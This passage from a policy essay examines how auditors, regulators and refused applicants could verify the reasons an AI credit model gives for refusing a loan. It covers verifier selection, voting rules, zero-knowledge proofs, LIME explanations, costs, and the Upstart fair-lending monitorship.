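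| Illinois, SB 315 | Whether a developer follows the rules on catastrophic risk | The developer | The public, with redactions |

None of these laws requires anyone to check the refused applicant's letter. The audits in California and Illinois mainly cover an organisation's risks and safety practices, while New York's cover bias in a tool. A developer could follow every safety rule in Illinois while a lender that rents its model sends false reasons to thousands of people. The laws are still useful here because they show how legislators choose and supervise verifiers.

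None of the three state laws uses random assignment, central payment or systematic repeat checks. They rely mainly on rules about qualifications and conflicts of interest, and on the threat of losing work or paying fines. Gujarat had several similar safeguards when 29% of its audits were false. The rate in California could differ, since American auditors may have more to fear from lawsuits and lost reputation, but Gujarat's results are a reason to want evidence that the safeguards work.

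### Appointing, paying and accrediting

For refusal letters, a regulator could copy the Gujarat system fairly closely. It would keep a list of qualified verifiers, draw one at random for each batch of letters, and pay the verifier a flat fee from a levy on all lenders. The lender then could not dismiss a strict verifier or bargain for a lenient one.

Random assignment also makes lenient verifiers easier to spot. Suppose two verifiers each receive 400 randomly chosen letters from the same group of lenders, and one rejects 40 while the other rejects 4. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, and neither verifier could claim that its clients were more honest. The regulator can then repeat some of the checks to find out whether one is too lenient or the other too strict.

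Central payment also has a weakness, because all the verifiers then depend on the regulator for their pay. This matters most when the operator is a public agency. If a government department wrongly refuses someone a benefit, verifiers appointed and paid by the same government may hesitate to say so. In such cases, it would be better for a court or an independent ombudsman to appoint and pay them.

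Different parties could also each choose a verifier, with the levy paying all the fees. The consumer group's verifier might be too quick to call a letter false, and the lender's too quick to excuse it, but the same pressure is unlikely to corrupt both. If both find that version 6 would have approved the applicant at £45,000, their agreement is good evidence.

Accreditation should test whether a verifier can find false reasons. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that an early version of SB 813 would have let applicants audit their own independence from industry. The final law leaves the criteria to a state agency. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe their standards and methods but sets no practical test. Citizen Portal reports that, at a hearing on an earlier draft of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust".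 A supporter said at the same hearing that registered auditors could give the public the same confidence in AI that audited accounts give them in businesses.

The Chamber's objection is a reason to test auditors, which the regulator could do with letters it knows to be false. Suppose each candidate has to identify at least 18 of 20 false letters. A candidate who normally catches 95% of them would pass about 92% of the time, while one who catches 70% would pass about 4% of the time. The regulator should mix in true letters, or a candidate could pass by calling every letter false.

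### Liability, publication and seats for those affected

Under an early version of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Such a presumption makes a certificate more valuable and encourages companies to look for the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The same rule would suit refused borrowers, since a verifier may not have tested the factor that led to the refusal.

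Verifiers could also be made liable to the applicant for careless work. This would give them a reason to be thorough, but it might drive small firms out and leave only a few large ones. A compromise is to make them liable for skipping a test they promised to run or inventing a result, but not for every honest error.

Publication rules differ. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report, and explain the redactions as far as confidentiality allows. AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe any material gaps in its evidence or access, but only in a report to the client. For refusal letters, the verifier should send the result directly to the applicant. It should also publish the lender's overall failure rate, the tests used and any gaps in access. The applicant's personal data can stay private.

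People who might be refused loans should have a say in which tests the verifiers run. SB 813 guarantees working-group places for safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It lists consumer, labour and civil-society groups among those the agency may consult, but does not guarantee them a place. Their knowledge would be useful even if none of them could read code. A tenants' group might know that a postcode boundary separates two ethnic communities and ask the verifiers to test applications from both sides.

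A seat gives applicants' representatives little influence unless they can also pay an expert and see the evidence. They could hold one share of the key under a threshold-access scheme, so that the lender and regulator could not decide between themselves which evidence to open.

### When verifiers disagree

SB 813 and AB 1405 contain no rule for verifiers who reach opposite conclusions, and Illinois requires only one auditor. A panel that checks refusal letters would need to agree on a rule for disagreements before its first case, or the lender could argue for whichever rule favoured it.

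Suppose three verifiers each approve 10% of false letters and reject 10% of true ones. The table compares three rules. The middle column again includes a 5% chance that the lender makes all three approve.

| Approvals needed to pass | False letters that pass, independent verifiers | False letters that pass, shared paymaster | True letters that fail, independent verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% |
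| Two | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| One | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% |

Unanimous approval gives applicants the most protection against false letters, but more than a quarter of true letters fail. Majority voting is more balanced. The bottom row also describes a unanimity rule, in which all three verifiers must agree before the regulator can find a letter false. Under that rule, the lender needs only one friendly verifier to avoid such a finding. Anyone who proposes unanimity should therefore specify whether it is required to approve a letter or to reject it.

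The best voting rule depends on what happens after a rejection. If the lender only has to repeat the calculation and send a corrected letter, a mistaken rejection does little harm, so requiring unanimous approval may be reasonable. If the lender faces a large fine, majority voting is fairer.

A right to publish dissent can accompany any of these rules. With independent verifiers and majority voting, 2.8% of false letters pass, but one verifier objects to about 96% of those, so published dissents would draw attention to them. With the shared paymaster, that share falls to about 13%, because all three verifiers have usually approved the false letters that pass.

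Dissenters can also be wrong. With independent verifiers, about 24% of true letters would pass with one mistaken objection. The rules should therefore require a dissenter to publish a result that others can test, such as "version 6 still refuses her at £45,000". The panel can rerun that query together and settle the matter in minutes. If the verifiers disagree about whether a test was realistic, they should publish both results and their reasons. If they disagree about whether the law permits using postcode, the regulator or a court has to decide.

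Majority voting with a right to publish dissent seems the best starting point for most loan disputes. A dissent based on a repeatable test should automatically trigger a rerun, even if the other two verifiers want to close the case.

### Cost, leaks and box-ticking

Several verifiers cost more than one, and METR's $400,000 of credits shows how expensive a large investigation can be. But checking a credit model's letter takes little computing time, so most of the cost is skilled labour. Suppose each check costs £200 and the lender refuses 10,000 people a month. Checking every letter would cost £2 million a month, while checking a random sample of 100 would cost £20,000, or £2 per refusal. The levy should also cover individual complaints, since few refused borrowers could afford a £200 check. The prices in Gujarat suggest that very cheap audits can be a waste of money.

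Small lenders would suffer most from fixed costs such as setting up test access. They could share software and verifiers, but one bug could then mislead everyone who relied on them. The regulator should have a few of these lenders' letters checked with different software.

Each additional verifier could also leak the model. If each of three has a 1% chance of doing so, the lender's total risk is about 3%. Verifiers can reduce this risk by running their tests in protected hardware, without taking copies. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and limit the notes and copies they make. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a dissent later. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years. A verifier can meet both aims by sealing its evidence and leaving it with a neutral custodian,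 provided that neither the verifier nor the lender can have it destroyed.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A verifier can confirm that a lender has a policy, a log and a signed form for every refusal without discovering that the stated reasons are false. Illinois asks auditors to assess whether a developer complies with the Act, which includes following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. If that framework demands little, the developer may find it easy to follow.

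Testing actual letters makes it harder to pass off a paper exercise as an audit. But a lender can prepare for predictable tests, as Meta did for searches of its Ad Library. So some tests should change from one audit to the next, and consumer groups could choose them after the lender has sent its letters.

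## One refused loan checked by four parties

Nobody appears to run all of these checks together yet, so the procedure in this section is an illustration. Its four parties are the refused applicant, the lender, an auditor and a regulator. The lender is also the developer, because it built the small neural network it uses to make a million decisions a year. Each application is entered into the network as a row of numbers, such as income and months in the job.

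The regulator has to set the pass marks before the checks start, including how far an explanation may differ from the model's behaviour. SAFE's *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, a policy letter from a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out that current rules do not settle what counts as a sufficient explanation or how to verify that it matches the model.

### Who sends what to whom

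1. Before launch, the lender publishes a commitment to version 6 of its model, the cut-off of 0.65, the settings for LIME and a secret random number. It also announces the date on which version 6 takes over.
2. The regulator draws an auditor at random. The lender gives the auditor a copy of version 6 and the opening key. The auditor checks the copy against the commitment, tests it on cases the lender has not seen, and reports to the regulator.
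3. The applicant sends the lender her application and a random number of her own.
4. The lender scores her at 0.58 and runs LIME with a seed made from the two random numbers. It sends her the refusal, the reasons, the statement about £45,000 and a signed receipt that lists her inputs, and it enters the receipt in the public log. It also seals the full record and splits the key among the regulator, the auditor and a representative of applicants.
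5. The applicant compares the inputs on her receipt with her own papers. She then tells the lender and the auditor that she contests the refusal, and gives the auditor her receipt.
6. Within seven days, the lender sends both of them a zero-knowledge proof of the decision and the LIME weights, and another of the statement about £45,000.
7. The auditor scores her application again with version 6, repeats LIME, and tries other incomes and postcodes. It sends the results to her and the lender.
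8. If the proofs and the auditor's results both support the letter, the technical check ends there. If both show that the letter is wrong, the lender must correct it and reconsider her application.
9. If the results conflict, or the lender misses its deadline, the regulator and one other key holder open the sealed record. The regulator reruns the decision and orders any correction.

The lender can wait to produce the proof until somebody contests a decision, because by then it has fixed everything the proof depends on. But it must keep the original files. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) warn in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that even recompiling the model for the proof software breaks the link with earlier proofs.

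They also note that converting a model into whole-number arithmetic can change its results by up to one part in a thousand. That makes no difference to an applicant who scored 0.58, but it could get an applicant who scored 0.6496 approved. The lender should therefore use the converted model for its real decisions too.

Steps 6 and 7 overlap deliberately. The applicant's own software can verify the proof, so she does not depend on the auditor's honesty for that part. The auditor can check things the proof does not cover, such as whether her postcode affected the decision.

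| Claim | Evidence | Who checks it | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record: the model received these inputs and returned 0.58 | Signed receipt, log entry and a rerun of version 6 | Applicant and auditor | Inputs she cannot observe, such as an internal fraud score |
| Model: the lender used version 6 for her decision, her reasons and everyone else | Commitment, proof and reruns of other people's decisions | Applicant's software and auditor | The proof software, and decisions that nobody reran |
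| Procedure: the lender ran LIME as declared | Proof and repeated calculation | Applicant's software and auditor | The proof software and its one-off setup |
| Faithfulness: the reasons match what changes the score | Altered applications scored by version 6 | Auditor | The auditor's choice of tests |
| Justification: the reasons are true of her and lawful | Her payslip, approval rates by group, and the law | Applicant for the facts, regulator or court for the law | The regulator's or court's judgement, and the data on protected groups |

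The auditor appears in four of the five rows, so a careless auditor would do a lot of damage. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for proving that US banks' models meet supervisors' requirements. It acknowledges that cryptography can show whose key signed a review but not whether the reviewer did any real work. The regulator would still need to repeat some of the auditor's tests.

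### What the proofs would cost

Yadav and colleagues took 1.17 minutes to prove one LIME explanation for a neural network. At that speed, a million proofs a year would take 19,500 server-hours, or more than two servers running all year. If applicants contest 1% of decisions, proving the explanations for only those would take 195 hours, or about eight days on one server.

| What the lender proves | Number of decisions | Server-hours a year |
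|---|---|---|
| LIME, neural network, every decision | 1,000,000 | 19,500 |
| LIME, neural network, contested decisions | 10,000 | 195 |
| LIME, random forest, contested decisions | 10,000 | 337 |
| BorderLIME, neural network, contested decisions | 10,000 | 808 |
| Average of 100 LIME runs, neural network, contested decisions | 10,000 | 19,500 |

The lender could also prove every decision without its explanation. Scaramuzza and colleagues needed 0.74 seconds to do this for a small network trained on the German credit data, so a million decisions would take about 205 hours. Adding the contested explanations would bring the total to roughly 400 hours a year. (The two experiments used different computers, so this is only a rough sum.)

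All these figures come from very small networks. The 1.17-minute figure came from a network with two layers of 16 units, and a real credit model may have hundreds of inputs and far more parameters. A lender also can't estimate its own proof time by scaling these figures in proportion to model size. Scaramuzza and colleagues report that proofs took about 7.8 seconds for image models with anywhere from 0.4 million to 3.5 million parameters, because their software padded every calculation to the same length. The largest of these models does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, so the result is surprising and somebody should try to repeat it. If each of LIME's 301 runs per explanation took 7.8 seconds to prove, 10,000 explanations would take about 6,500 hours.

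Even so, skilled labour would probably cost more than computing. If an auditor charges £200 per case, 10,000 contested cases a year would cost £2 million. The 195 server-hours would cost £585 at an assumed £3 an hour. The parties would save more by automating the auditor's routine tests than by speeding up the proofs.

### A wrong income in a valid proof

Suppose the applicant earns £38,000, but her credit file lists £30,000. The lender's proof is still valid, and the auditor gets the same 0.58 and the same weights, as would the regulator.

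Only the applicant is likely to catch this, by comparing her receipt with her payslip. The lender must then score her again at £38,000. If the lowest income that would have been enough is £45,000, the lender will still refuse her, but she will know she is £7,000 short rather than £15,000, which may change what she does next.

Uddin and colleagues found a similar fault in real US mortgage records. Some entries contained a sentinel code, a number that stands for something other than a measurement, such as a missing value. Their software treated the code as an ordinary number, which distorted the difference in approval rates they wanted to prove. They investigated because the code also disrupted the proof, which a plausible wrong number, like £30,000, would not have done. They now publish and commit to rules for cleaning the data, which would catch an impossible income but would miss a wrong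 one that looks plausible.

### A different model for the explanations

Now suppose version 6 lowers the applicant's score because of her postcode, but the lender generates her reasons with a second model that ignores postcodes. When she contests the refusal, the lender has to prove that one committed model produced both the decision and the reasons. It can't, because version 6 gives different weights from those in her reasons, and the second model doesn't match the commitment. Her software detects this fault, and the auditor detects it independently by repeating LIME on version 6 and finding that her postcode counted against her.

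A more careful lender would commit to the tamer model, give it to the auditor, and secretly score everyone with the other model. A proof describes the committed files, not the running service, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. If both models refuse the applicant, the lender can put the tamer model's score on her receipt and pass every check. Her letter then correctly explains why the tamer model would have refused her, not why the model that scored her did.

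The lender does not have that option with people whom only the secret model refuses, because it cannot prove a refusal that the committed model would not give. If there are 300 such people and each has a 1% chance of contesting the refusal, there is a 95% chance that at least one will.

The auditor can check decisions without waiting for complaints. Scaramuzza and colleagues' small credit model took 6.7 millionths of a second to score an application without a proof, so rerunning a million decisions would take about seven seconds. But the lender would have to hand over a million people's applications. Running the test in an enclave would let the auditor find mismatches without seeing the applications. The lender could still hide a mismatch by falsifying an input that applicants never see.

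### A true reason that breaks the law

In the third case, the lender is honest. The letter gives postcode as the main reason, the proof is valid, and changing the postcode changes the score as the letter implies. The first four claims hold, but running the model again cannot show whether the lender was entitled to use postcode.

That decision belongs to the regulator or a court, and it depends on which law applies. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), by the law firm Relman Colfax, sets out two routes under US law. If postcode predicts repayment solely or largely because it reveals an applicant's race, it is a close proxy for race, and using it can count as intentional discrimination. Otherwise, a court would test for disparate impact by asking whether the model disproportionately harms a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether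 a less discriminatory model would serve that need as well.

If courts accept the federal rule of July 2026, it closes the second route for ordinary credit. Two authorities could therefore agree on all the technical evidence about the applicant's postcode and still reach opposite conclusions. She still benefits from the honest letter, because she would have had no reason to raise the question if the lender had blamed her income.

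### When the lender rents a language model

Suppose the lender replaces version 6 with a large language model that it rents from a developer. The developer will not share the weights, sign the model's answers or produce proofs.

| Check | What is left of it |
|---|---|
| Receipt and log | Both still work for the application, the lender's instructions and the reply |
| Commitment to the model | Drops out, because the lender never holds the weights |
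| Proof of the decision and reasons | Drops out, because producing it requires the weights |
| Exact recomputation | Drops out, because the auditor controls neither the version nor the randomness |
| Counterfactual tests | Possible with repeated runs, until the developer changes or retires the model |
| Sealed record | Shows what went in and came out, but cannot reproduce the decision |
| Legal review | Still possible, with weaker evidence about what caused the refusal |

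The applicant can still spot an incorrect income figure. Nobody can reliably establish which model refused her, and the auditor can only estimate whether the stated reasons are faithful. The regulator could try to compel the developer to cooperate, if it has that power.

Even with cooperation, the checks would be slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a method that runs a seven-billion-parameter model on secret shares and plants test inputs to detect cheating. The method takes 22.1 seconds to produce one token, so a million one-token decisions would take over 6,000 hours.

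The lender could avoid most of these losses by using the language model only to read documents. For instance, the model could extract the income from a payslip and pass the figure to version 6, which would make the decision. The figure would appear on the applicant's receipt, where she could correct it, and the other checks would work as before.

### How far real projects have got

Researchers have built parts of this procedure. Nobody had fully implemented verification of every stage of an AI system, according to a 2025 proposal for doing so that Scaramuzza and colleagues quote in an earlier survey. In their later paper, they describe an exchange in which a financial institution commits to a credit-risk model and proves a score to an auditor. They built and timed the software, but the institution and auditor are imaginary, and the proof does not cover an explanation. They leave industry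 case studies for future work. *Post Quantum Credit Scoring* (2026) combines four privacy techniques, including hashing and zero-knowledge proofs, to protect credit data rather than to check reasons.

Uddin and colleagues trained a model with four inputs on real US mortgage applications from 2022 and proved the gap between its approval rates for white and nonwhite applicants. They split 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved each batch in under four seconds, so the whole calculation took about two minutes. The proved gap was within 0.0029 of the gap in the full test data.

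Their design lets the regulator supply a random number that selects the applications, so that the bank can't pick favourable ones. A bank could still remove awkward applications from the pool before the number arrives, so they propose that the bank commit to the whole pool when it files its compulsory mortgage data. They had not implemented that step. Their experiment used a fixed number, involved no bank or regulator, and lacked a separate commitment to the model's weights. Their software could not yet handle gradient-boosted trees, a common type of credit model.

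In December 2020, the online lending platform Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax monitor its model after two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns about the company's use of data on borrowers' education. This is the closest thing to a joint check of a working lender, though it used no zero-knowledge proofs. Under the agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Upstart signed the contract with the monitor, but the monitor chose the tests after consulting all sides.

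Separately, the US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, had Upstart report significant changes to the model before making them and test the model for adverse effects on particular groups. Upstart ran those tests itself and sent the CFPB the results.

Relman Colfax found no evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but cautioned that its method could miss combinations of inputs that did. It also found that the model approved Black applicants less often. Upstart adopted nearly all its recommendations. One recommendation was to look for a less discriminatory model whenever a protected group's approval rate fell below 90% of the comparison group's.

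The monitor also found an alternative model that would probably have reduced the gap. But Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could not recommend simply switching to the alternative. The lender in the illustration could also replace its model before a refused applicant's check is finished, so it has to keep version 6 after replacing it.

The parties then disagreed about how accurate an alternative model must be. Suppose the existing model scores 0.80 for accuracy, with a likely range of 0.78 to 0.82, and a fairer one scores 0.79. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score falls within that range. Upstart compared the two models directly and could reject the fairer one if the 0.01 difference was statistically reliable. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy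 may rarely if ever adopt a fairer model.

Upstart offered its own method of finding alternatives and claimed it could substantially reduce the gaps in approval rates. The monitor did not validate that claim, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024). The monitorship covered how the model treated groups, not whether individual refusal letters were true. It ended in March 2024 with the dispute over accuracy unresolved.
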